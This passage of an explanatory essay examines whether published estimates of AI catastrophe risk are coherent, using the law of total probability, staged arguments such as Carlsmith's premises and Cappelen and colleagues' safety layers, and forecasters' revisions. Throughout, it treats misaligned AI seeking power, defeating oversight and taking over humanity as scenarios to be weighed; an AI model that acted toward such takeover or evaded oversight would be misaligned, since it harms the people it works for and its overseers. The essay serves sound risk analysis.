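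Kokotajlo gave no such figure at that point. Patel introduced him as someone who believes AI is likely to kill us all within a few years, but Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't think "we will probably all be dead in a couple years". He thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge by then unless people substantially slow the AI companies down. This is a scenario estimate for a different event, and comparing it with the 70% requires knowing how likely he thinks a substantial slowdown is.

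### Two estimates and no weight

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a November talk in which Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said that building AI as quickly as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also gave an overall chance of "maybe 20 percent" that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. He did not say how likely it is that AI will be built as quickly as possible.

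If both figures covered the same event and period, they would limit the missing weight. The fastest path contributes half its weight to the overall risk, so if the total were 20%, its weight could be at most 40%. It would be exactly 40% only if every slower path were safe. Christiano clearly doesn't think that, since he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. If that meant a 10% risk on the slower paths, the fastest path would have a weight of 25%.

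But the figures don't cover the same period. The coin flip has no deadline, while the 20% is for one year. If only half the takeovers on the fastest path came within the year, the risk for that year on that path would be 25%, and the path could have a weight of up to 80%. The 20% also includes collateral damage short of a takeover. So these two numbers can't establish what Christiano thinks about the speed of AI development. Wilkins's opening sentence combines the probability from one statement with the period from the other when it gives a coin toss as perhaps the best odds of averting takeover "over the next year or so".

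### Hopeful scenarios that overlap

Plan A and "everything else" form a partition, meaning that every outcome falls into exactly one of them, but many lists of scenarios overlap or leave outcomes out. Someone might give separate estimates for solved alignment, a coordinated slowdown and a long wait before very powerful AI. The story in *AI 2040* fits all three, because researchers solve alignment during an agreed slowdown that the AI Futures Project says delays superintelligence by ten years. A race that soon produces misaligned superintelligence fits none of them.

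"Long timelines" also needs a date before anyone can give it a weight. Suppose it means that no intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel, the AI researcher Ege Erdil would give that around 80%, and Kokotajlo less than 50%.

Take an invented forecaster, Felix, whose overall estimate is 40% and who also says:

| | Weight | Risk | Weight × risk |
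|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alignment | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Coordinated slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Long timelines | 40% | 15% | 6 points |

His overall estimate is more than twice his highest scenario estimate. The three scenarios aren't a partition, because the list omits a fourth case in which none of them holds. If they were a partition, his estimates would badly fail the range test.

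The three scenarios contribute at most 1.5 + 2 + 6 = 9.5 percentage points to the overall estimate of catastrophe, and less if some catastrophes fall in two scenarios at once. If that estimate is 40%, at least 40 − 9.5 = 30.5 points must come from the fourth world, so that world must have a probability of at least 30.5%.

Whether Felix can accept this depends on how much he thinks the scenarios overlap. His three weights add up to 90%, so if no two of the scenarios could happen together, the fourth world would get only 10% and his overall estimate couldn't exceed 19.5%. If slowdowns and solved alignment happened only with long timelines, the three scenarios together would cover just 40% of futures and leave 60% for the fourth world. Any weight for the fourth world from 30.5% to 60% is consistent with his estimates. Felix is therefore coherent if he expects the three scenarios to tend to occur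 together, which seems natural if a slowdown lengthens timelines and gives researchers more time.

He must also think the fourth world, an unslowed race with unsolved alignment and short timelines, is dangerous. Overall, 60% of his futures are safe, and 34 of those 60 points have long timelines (85% of 40). That leaves at most 26 points of safe futures for the fourth world, which also has at least 30.5 points of catastrophe. Its risk is then at least 30.5 / 56.5, or 54%. Felix never mentioned this world, but anyone can ask him whether he considers it that dangerous, and many people would say it is.

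If Felix hadn't given an overall estimate, his other figures would still have limited it. The formula from the dart-throwing example gives a window for each scenario: 1.5% to 71.5% for solved alignment, 2% to 82% for a slowdown and 6% to 66% for long timelines. His overall estimate has to lie in all three, so between 6% and 66%. When someone has said nothing about how the scenarios overlap, no further check is possible, because any figure inside all the windows is consistent with some set of overlaps.

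### Overlapping scenarios that leave nothing out

It is tempting to blame the missing world for the failure of the range test, and to think that a complete list would repair it. Overlap alone is enough to break it. Imagine three equally likely worlds, with a catastrophe only in the middle one:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | yes | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Scenario B | no | yes | yes | 1/2 |
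| Catastrophe | no | yes | no | 1/3 overall |

In an example with three equally likely worlds, one scenario covers worlds 1 and 2 and the other covers worlds 2 and 3, so at least one scenario must occur. If only world 2 is dangerous, the risk is 1/2 in each scenario but 1/3 overall, because world 2 counts toward both scenarios' estimates while each safe world counts toward only one. If worlds 1 and 3 are the dangerous ones instead, the risk is still 1/2 in each scenario but 2/3 overall.

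Something similar could happen with real forecasts. A country might sign a slowdown agreement because it had seen frightening evidence, because its voters disliked AI, or for both reasons. If a forecaster thinks catastrophe is most likely when both causes are present, her overall estimate could correctly be lower than her estimate for either cause, even if she is certain that at least one of them will occur.

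### Turning the list into a partition

The safest fix is to list every combination of the scenarios happening or not happening, as Anna would for a slowdown and solved alignment. Three scenarios give eight combinations and four give 16, which is more than most people want to work through.

A shorter way is to put the scenarios in order and assign each future to the first one that applies. Felix's list then becomes "alignment solved", "a slowdown, but alignment not solved", "long timelines, but neither of the others" and "none of the three". Every future falls into exactly one of these four categories.

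Felix can't simply carry his old estimates over to the new list. His 10% for a slowdown is an average over slowdowns with and without solved alignment. Suppose half of all slowdowns come with solved alignment, and the risk in those futures is 2%. They contribute 0.2 of the slowdown's 2 points. The other half, with a weight of 10%, has to supply 1.8 points, so its risk is 18%. With a similar correction for long timelines, his figures might become:

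| | Weight | Risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Slowdown, alignment not solved | 10% | 18% | 1.8 points |
| Long timelines only | 15% | 26% | 3.9 points |
| None of the three | 45% | 73% | 32.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 40 points |

The 40% that had seemed too high is now between 5% and 73%. Only the first row keeps its original risk. Reversing the order would keep the 15% for long timelines and change the other risks, so anyone using this method should ask the forecaster for new estimates in the chosen order.

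### Finding the lowest and highest coherent estimate

Sometimes a forecaster has stated only a few figures and nobody can ask for the rest. If only some of the overlaps between scenarios are known, calculating separate ranges no longer uses all the information. A more general method is linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum when the unknowns in it must satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. In 1854 the English logician George Boole posed the problem of finding the narrowest limits on one probability from others, and in 1965 the American logician Theodore Hailperin showed that linear programming solves it.

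The method has three steps:

1. List the basic worlds, meaning every combination of the scenarios, and split each into a part with a catastrophe and a part without. The unknowns are the probabilities of these parts. None can be negative, and they add up to 100%.
2. Write each stated figure as a constraint on the unknowns. A weight of 20% for a slowdown means that the parts with a slowdown add up to 20%. A risk of 10% with a slowdown means that P(D and S) − 0.10 × P(S) = 0. This is linear even if the forecaster never stated P(S).
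3. Find the lowest and highest possible total for the parts with a catastrophe. If no set of probabilities satisfies all the constraints, the stated figures are incoherent.

Every value between the lowest and highest totals is also coherent, because any weighted average of two solutions is a solution. De Finetti called the general result the fundamental theorem of probability. If someone's stated probabilities are coherent, the coherent probabilities for any further event form an interval, which may be a single point. Kokotajlo's 80% is an example of the single-point case, because his overall estimate, his risk for Plan A and his odds of Plan A leave only one possible value for the rest.

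Felix's first two scenarios make an example small enough to solve by hand. Leave out long timelines and his overall estimate, and suppose he has said that half of all slowdowns come with solved alignment. The four basic worlds then have known weights: 10% for both, 10% for a slowdown only, 20% for solved alignment only and 60% for neither. The unknowns are the points of catastrophe in each. His two scenario estimates require that

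both + slowdown only = 2 points

both + alignment only = 1.5 points.

Adding the two equations counts "both" twice, so the overall estimate is 3.5 − both + neither. The estimate is lowest when "both" is 1.5 points, its maximum, and "neither" is zero. It is highest when "both" is zero and every future in "neither" ends in catastrophe.

| | Weight | Lowest | Lowest, with two comparisons | Highest |
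|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slowdown only | 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Alignment only | 20% | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| Overall estimate | 100% | 2% | 12% | 63.5% |

The lowest solution is absurd because it makes a race with unsolved alignment perfectly safe. Felix can rule it out without giving more numbers if he agrees that "neither" is at least as risky as "slowdown only", and that "both" is no riskier than "alignment only". Each comparison is a linear inequality, and together they raise the lowest coherent overall estimate from 2% to 12%. The second comparison limits "both" to a third of the 1.5 points for solved alignment, or 0.5. That leaves at least 1.5 of the 2 points for slowdown to "slowdown only", a risk of at least 15%. The first comparison then means "neither" also has a risk of at least 15%, which comes to at least 9 points. Adding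 the points for solved alignment, "slowdown only" and "neither" gives a total of at least 12.

A forecaster who won't commit to a single weight can give a range, such as 15% to 25%, which adds two more inequalities. A range requires less precision than a single number, so it may suit people who distrust precise figures. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reminds policymakers that they can also ask experts for things other than probabilities when there is so little evidence.

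The method can also reveal mistakes that checking each window separately does not. If Felix's overall estimate were 70%, it would fit both scenarios' windows (1.5% to 71.5% and 2% to 82%) but exceed the highest coherent value of 63.5%. An opponent could then sell him a $1 ticket on catastrophe for 70 cents and buy three $1 tickets from him for a total of 63.5 cents, one on a slowdown with a catastrophe (2 cents), one on solved alignment with a catastrophe (1.5 cents) and one on neither scenario happening (60 cents). If a catastrophe happens, the opponent owes Felix $1, but Felix owes at least as much on the three tickets, because any catastrophe must come with a slowdown, with solved alignment or with neither. The opponent therefore gains at least 6.5 cents whatever happens.

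## Why does multiplying through a chain of steps give a different answer from asking directly?

A popular way to estimate p(doom) is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe: somebody builds advanced AI, the AI is misaligned, it seeks power, and it succeeds. The forecaster estimates how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the probabilities. The result is often far from the figure the same person gives when asked directly for the overall probability.

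Like Felix's reordered list, the chain is a partition if we sort futures by the first step that fails. Take another invented forecaster, Greta, who gives the four steps probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 40%. Their product is 8%. The other 92% of futures leave the chain somewhere, and each exit has a risk of its own:

| Where the chain ends | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
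| Nobody builds advanced AI | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Advanced AI is aligned | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Misaligned AI doesn't seek power | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| AI seeks power and fails | 12% | 15% | 1.8 points |
| AI seeks power and succeeds | 8% | 100% | 8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 16 points |

Catastrophe can still happen when a step in the chain doesn't. An aligned AI could help a terrorist build a weapon, and a failed takeover could do terrible damage. The risk in these futures is fairly low, averaging below 9%, but they are so likely that including them doubles the total.

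In symbols, let a₁ to a₄ be the probabilities of the steps, each given all the earlier ones. Let r₁ to r₄ be the risks if the chain breaks at each step, and R the risk if it never breaks. The law of total probability then becomes

P(D) = (1 − a₁)r₁ + a₁(1 − a₂)r₂ + a₁a₂(1 − a₃)r₃ + a₁a₂a₃(1 − a₄)r₄ + a₁a₂a₃a₄R.

Multiplying the steps gives only a₁a₂a₃a₄. If R is 100%, as it is for Greta, this product equals the overall estimate only when every exit term is zero. A narrow definition of doom can make them zero. If Greta counts only takeovers by misaligned AI, she excludes anything that happens with an aligned one, and 8% is her full estimate for that narrower question.

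### Which gaps are contradictions

Exit terms can't be negative, so when completing the chain means catastrophe, the product is the lowest overall estimate that fits the steps. If Greta says 5% when she thinks about catastrophe directly, she contradicts herself, because she has already given a successful takeover an 8% chance.

A direct estimate of 30% would be consistent with the steps. It would mean that the exits contribute 22 points, which is an average risk of 24% across the other 92% of futures. She would contradict herself only if she had also said something about the exits that rules out that average. For example, if she thought no exit had a risk above 10%, her overall estimate couldn't be higher than 8 + 9.2 = 17.2%.

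### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote as an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, sets out their median answers from May 2023 beside his own. Each premise assumes the ones above it:

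| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
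| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% a year later. Modest increases in the individual numbers are enough to double a product of six. Raising his first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, would have brought the product to 10.4%.

The superforecasters' stated 1% is nearly five times their product. Risky exits can't explain this, because the 1% is their estimate that all six premises are true. A likelier reason is that both rows contain group medians, and the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Three coherent forecasters and two steps are enough to show it:

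| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Irene | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Jonas | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the median estimates for each step gives 1%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 9%. A similar mismatch could have arisen among superforecasters if they agreed that catastrophe was unlikely but disagreed about which premise would fail. Some of them may also have contradicted themselves, but we can't tell from the medians. Good Judgment did ask each reviewer in its survey whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

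In answer to two further questions, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. For one person, those two figures would imply an overall estimate of at least 2.4% by 2200. That is compatible with 1% by 2070, because the longer period includes another 130 years in which a catastrophe could happen.

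Breaking the estimate into steps did show where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed, which can't be seen from the overall figures. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than he did, 42% against 21%. For the last three, his combined probability was about fifty times theirs, 25% against 0.5%. Part of that gap comes from the last premise, which asks whether permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this substantially a matter of philosophy. If the superforecasters had given it his 95% instead of their 40%, the product of all their premises would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

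### Routes that the chain leaves out

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, used five stages when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. An alignment researcher's reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, reproduces them. The blogger puts the chance that somebody eventually builds artificial superintelligent agents at 90%. He then gives 30% to ordinary training leaving them catastrophically misaligned, 30% to better alignment methods failing too, 40% to nobody shutting the systems down after a near miss, and 80% to the systems being able to defeat humanity:

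0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 2.6%.

One objection in the reply is that this leaves out misuse. Someone could order an obedient superintelligence to do something horrific, and Bentham's Bulldog himself gives misuse a probability of 8%. If that doesn't overlap with the danger already counted, his total is 10.6%, four times the product. For misuse to add 8 points, its average risk would have to be only about 9% in the futures where superintelligence arrives and doesn't defeat humanity by itself.

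His figures are consistent because he gives 2.6% as his estimate for misalignment alone. Anyone who quotes it as his p(doom) leaves out most of the risk he sees. The reply lists other risks the estimate omits, including a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most others are aligned, and people gradually losing influence because they can't compete with AI. Bentham's Bulldog could accept either as a real danger without changing any of his five numbers.

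A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to include such exits in 2025. The starting point was a list by Shapira, the debate host, of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". The writer put a probability on most of them. The chance that the claims standing in the way of a takeover all fail is

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 18.5%.

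However, the writer's flowchart gave 30.63%. The writer also estimated a 20% chance that an aligned superintelligence would fail to bring about a good future. If this 20% applies to every future in which superintelligence arrives but turns out harmless or gets aligned, it adds 12.2 points, because those futures have a combined probability of about 61%. The total then matches the published figure to within rounding.

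The writer then cut 30.63% to 2.76% by multiplying it by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too. If the 2.76% and the steps are all the writer's considered beliefs, they contradict each other, since the steps imply a total of at least 18.5%. Someone who defers to other people about the total also has to lower the probability of at least one step. The writer kept the adjusted total separate from the steps, treating the flowchart's figure as a view formed before considering anyone else's opinion.

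In 2026 the writer called these multipliers a mistake and published a new estimate of 17.42%. This was a weighted average of the flowchart's new result, 42.22%, and a superforecaster median of 0.88%, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters. Nearly all of the rise came from changing the adjustment, since the old multipliers would have cut 42.22% to 3.8%. The new post gives the 2025 figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, which differ from those first published.

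### Chains of safeguards

A chain can also consist of ways to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of safety. Scientific barriers may prevent extremely powerful AI (technical plateau), or humanity may ban it (cultural plateau). If neither happens, the AI's goals may keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so p(doom) is the product of the failure probabilities, each given that the earlier layers failed.

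Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary forecasters:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

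They conclude that p(doom) is significant, at least 5% or so, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence in particular layers. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must put the chance that alignment or oversight works above 75% to stay below 5%. They also report a p(doom) of roughly 24% to 81% for a forecaster who gives every layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

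These exits carry no risk, because a layer counts as working only if it saves humanity. The definitions have to be strict for this to hold. Cappelen and colleagues, for example, count something as a technical plateau only if it also rules out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. A forecaster who took "alignment" to mean only that the AI does what its owner wants would give that layer too high a probability of working, and the product would be too low.

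Leaving out a way to survive makes the product too high, the opposite of leaving out a route to catastrophe. If a fifth safeguard had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's p(doom) would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and R in the formula would be 80%. For a chain like this, a direct estimate below the product may only mean that the person has another safeguard in mind. A direct estimate above the product is a contradiction if the four layers guarantee survival.

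### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for how splitting an event into stages can make almost anything look improbable. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes him as saying that people don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and tend to give each stage a middling probability.

Failing to update can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist in the table are equally likely to be right. Each layer, taken by itself, has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives 6.25%. But by the law of total probability, the right answer is the average of the pessimist's 65.61% and the optimist's 0.01%, or 32.8%. If the first layer fails, the pessimist is probably right, so the later layers are much less likely to work. Given the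 earlier failures, the four layers' chances of failing are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 32.8%.

Someone who directly estimates 33% and also gives each layer a 50% chance of working isn't necessarily contradicting themselves. If they meant each layer by itself, the figures are consistent, and whoever multiplied them made the mistake. The figures do conflict if they meant each layer's chance of working after the earlier ones had failed.

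Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and denies committing it, because he explicitly assumes at each stage that the earlier safeguards have failed. He contrasts his estimate with the forecaster Nate Silver's staged argument about Donald Trump's candidacy, in which surviving the first three stages would have made surviving the rest very likely. According to the reply, stating the assumption is probably not enough. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment has turned out to be hard, and the companies may have been careless too. A forecaster has to imagine that world before judging whether people would shut the AI down. The reply's objection is that Bentham's Bulldog instead appeals to "the outside view on each step".

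Estimates for likely steps that are pulled toward 50% would lower the product even if the forecaster perfectly conditioned each step on the earlier ones. In Costello and Watts's model of noisy judgement, someone who misreads 5% of cases estimates a true probability of 95% as 90.5% on average. The error is small for one step, but over six such steps it lowers the product from 74% to 55%.

Multiplication lowers the probability of whatever lies at the end of the chain, so it can favour pessimists as well as optimists. The reply imagines someone who thinks humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 and so on for a century. Giving each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival produces a 63% chance of doom. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks Carlsmith's report may bias people towards low estimates by framing the problem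 as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. Four steps at 70% each give a 24% chance of catastrophe if all four are needed to cause it, but a 76% chance of never reaching safety if all four are needed to get there.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who don't use stages make mistakes too, because they often forget how many things must be true for an argument to hold. Direct estimates can also be inflated for reasons unrelated to the danger. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%, then worked through Carlsmith's questions and got about a hundredth of that. The sceptic thought both wordings were meant to describe the same outcome, and explained the direct figure as "hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting 0%. Another cut an estimate of 1.5% to 1% after a similar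 calculation, according to the reasons Rosenberg and colleagues collected.

In the first case, the law of total probability didn't require the sceptic to change the 0.2% estimate, because routes outside Carlsmith's chain could have accounted for almost all of it. But the sceptic mentioned no such routes and halved the estimate to 0.1%, which is still about fifty times the product of the steps.

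## Can an overall figure lie outside every scenario figure without being a mistake?

Another sceptic in the same study, who had put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in a hundred million, did have to change an estimate. On a call, the sceptic guessed there was maybe a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would prompt a revision, almost certainly upward. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptic then realised the present figure might be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

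An estimate is too low today if it would rise in half of all futures and stay the same in the other half, because its average in seven years would then be higher than its current value. The average can equal the current value only if the estimate falls in the other half. Since it can't fall below zero, it could at most double, on average, in the futures where it rises.

The tenfold increase would be right if, for example, there were an even chance of bad news that would make the original figure 19 times as large, and the figure would otherwise stay the same, since (1 + 19) / 2 = 10. The sceptic, now at one in ten million, should then expect to return to one in a hundred million if nothing alarming happens by 2030. But the sceptic soon multiplied the figure by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

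### Today's estimate and the expected future one

This rule is the law of total probability again, with a person's own future estimates as the scenarios. Suppose the sceptic will give one of the figures q₁, q₂ and so on in 2030. Someone who expects to learn from evidence and reason well about it should trust that later figure, so the scenario estimate given "I will say q₁ in 2030" is simply q₁. The law then becomes

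P(D) = P(I will say q₁) × q₁ + P(I will say q₂) × q₂ + …

Today's estimate is therefore the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this kind of trust in one's later opinions "reflection".

An estimate can be more likely to move one way than the other if the less likely move is larger, as with Anna's. Yael, a concerned participant, had an estimate of 22.9%, which would fall to 19.4% or rise to 30.5% depending on the answer to the question about dangerous abilities. Yael thought the fall was more than twice as likely as the rise, which would be more than twice as large.

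The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. The chance that an estimate will reach some level can't exceed today's estimate divided by that level. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, it would be inconsistent for a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% to see more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%.

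The rule has conditions:

- The event and the deadline have to stay the same. "Within the next decade" covers different years in 2026 and in 2030, so those two estimates needn't match even on average.
- The person has to trust the process that will produce the later estimate. Someone who expects to stop worrying merely from getting used to AI, or from taking a job at an AI company, has no reason to worry less today.
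- If the catastrophe would kill the forecaster, futures in which it has already happened count as 100%, though nobody is there to say so. Take a person who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 40%, including 10 points before 2030. The estimates this person might live to give in 2030 should average (40 − 10) / 0.9 = 33%, not 40%.

### Different events, deadlines and dates

An overall estimate outside the range of the scenario estimates is a contradiction only if all the figures are about the same thing. One concerned participant lowered an estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, at least at first, for example because the AI keeps them alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively gave such futures 10%, so an estimate for takeover of any kind would still have been about 65%.

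Suppose the same person put the risk of extinction at 60% without a slowdown and 30% with one. An overall estimate of 65% for takeover would be above both without being a mistake, because AI could take over without causing extinction. To find out whether the overall estimate includes such cases, one could ask, "Would it count if AI took control and most people lived?"

The choice of event matters more for people with low estimates. At the start of the study, the median sceptic put existential catastrophe at 0.1% but gave a 1% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. For the concerned group, the medians were 25% and 32%.

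News reports often mix such events. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which isn't the same as extinction.

An overall figure can also lie outside every scenario figure because it has a different deadline. Globaia converts a risk by 2100 into a yearly risk by assuming that the yearly risk stays the same for 75 years. On that assumption, a 10% risk over one decade becomes about 55% by 2100. Someone could therefore give an overall estimate of 55% by 2100 and scenario estimates of 5% and 15% for the next ten years without contradiction. The assumption is doubtful, since many people expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but it shows how large the gap could be.

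James, one of the sceptics, said that his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. For a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, the median sceptic gave a 7.6% chance before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that.

Differences in the period covered or the breadth of the event can excuse a mismatch in only one direction. A longer period can't have less risk than a shorter one it contains, and a broad event can't be less likely than a narrow one it includes. If someone gives 8% overall by 2100 and scenario estimates of 10% and 15% for the next decade, the different deadlines make the contradiction worse.

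An overall figure can be higher or lower than scenario figures given at a different date. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% but had been about 20% two years earlier. The old 20% would probably be lower than any scenario estimates he gave in 2023.

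Changing an estimate isn't a contradiction either. Someone whose estimate is 20% can consistently think there is up to a 25% chance that it will later rise to 80%. Asking "Do you still hold the older figure?" is enough to find out whether the two figures conflict.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton's published estimates differ for another reason. In 2024 he said on video that he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He arrives at 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

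Each figure is usually quoted without the explanation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, while ZME Science reports the "10% to 20%" that he gave on BBC Radio 4. He could hold both estimates of the same event at the same time, because one comes from his own reasoning and the other also allows for the chance that his reasoning is wrong.

This could easily make an overall estimate look incoherent. Take an invented forecaster, Lena, who gives a slowdown a 30% chance and assumes that other people do too. She trusts her own model one fifth and other people's opinions four fifths:

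| | Risk without a slowdown | Risk with a slowdown | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's own model | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| Other people's opinions | 6.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Adjusted view | 19.2% | 5.2% | 15% |

Every row obeys the law. But if Lena gives her adjusted 15% in an interview and then uses her own model to explain how AI works in each scenario, people will hear 15% overall, 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, which puts the overall estimate below both scenario estimates. Asking her "Is that what you'd say if you didn't know anyone else's opinion?" would reveal that she adjusted only the overall estimate for other people's opinions.

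If she bases a decision on the adjusted 15%, the scenario estimates that go with it are 19.2% and 5.2%. (Mixing each column in the same proportions works only because she and the others agree about the odds of a slowdown. If they had thought one less likely than she did, its occurrence would be a reason to trust her model more.)

A sceptic in the institute's study did something similar, doubling an estimate because most people's were higher and citing the "wisdom of the crowds". If the sceptic had left the scenario estimates unchanged, then for any event the sceptic considered irrelevant, the overall estimate would have been twice both the estimate if the event happened and the estimate if it didn't.

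Language models' estimates may reflect other people's opinions more than the models' own views. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The middle 90% of models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. A model that takes its overall figure from a survey but works out its scenario figures itself would have the same mismatch as Lena.

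### Learning of a slowdown and imposing one

The most interesting exception arises when the scenario figures are interventional estimates, meaning estimates for a scenario that somebody brings about from outside. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or not very dangerous. She expects governments to find out which and to slow development only if the danger is high:

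| | Risk in a race | Risk with a slowdown | What governments do | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger (50%) | 60% | 20% | slow down | 20% |
| Low danger (50%) | 1% | 5% | race | 1% |
| Average | 30.5% | 12.5% | | 10.5% |

She thinks a slowdown would do harm if the danger is low, perhaps because it would push development from fairly careful companies into secret projects. Her overall estimate is 10.5%. If somebody imposed a slowdown without knowing the level of danger, the risk would be 12.5%, and if somebody imposed a race, it would be 30.5%. Her beliefs are coherent even though her overall estimate is below both figures.

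The law of total probability applies to the estimates she would hold after *learning* whether a slowdown had happened, not to the 12.5% and 30.5%. If she learned of a slowdown, she would infer that the danger was high, and her estimate would be 20%. If she learned of a race, she would infer that the danger was low, and her estimate would be 1%. Each has a 50% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

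The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an interventional estimate as P(D|do(S)) to distinguish it from P(D|S). If H stands for the level of danger, and nothing else affects both the slowdown and the risk, the two are

P(D|S) = the sum over H of P(H|S) × P(D|S and H)

P(D|do(S)) = the sum over H of P(H) × P(D|S and H).

Ordinary and interventional scenario estimates use the same risks but weight them differently. An ordinary estimate uses the probability of each level of danger *given* a slowdown, while an interventional estimate uses the probability of each level before anyone knows whether there will be a slowdown. A reader could wrongly conclude from the forecaster's 20% and 1% that slowdowns cause catastrophes, just as hospital statistics could make it look as if hospitals cause death. But in her example, the slowdown cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when the danger is high.

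An overall estimate outside both interventional estimates still reveals something about a person's beliefs. If a slowdown were safer than a race at every level of danger, the overall estimate would have to lie between the two, because the actual risk at each level would be at least the risk with a slowdown and at most the risk in a race. So anyone whose overall estimate is below both must think that a slowdown is sometimes the safer choice and a race sometimes is, and that the world tends to choose well. An overall estimate above both implies that it tends to choose badly. (This assumes that an imposed slowdown works as well as a voluntary one would in the same circumstances.)

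Many people who want a slowdown would reject the idea that a race is ever safer, so they can't use this explanation for an overall estimate outside the range.

### Which kind of estimate did people give?

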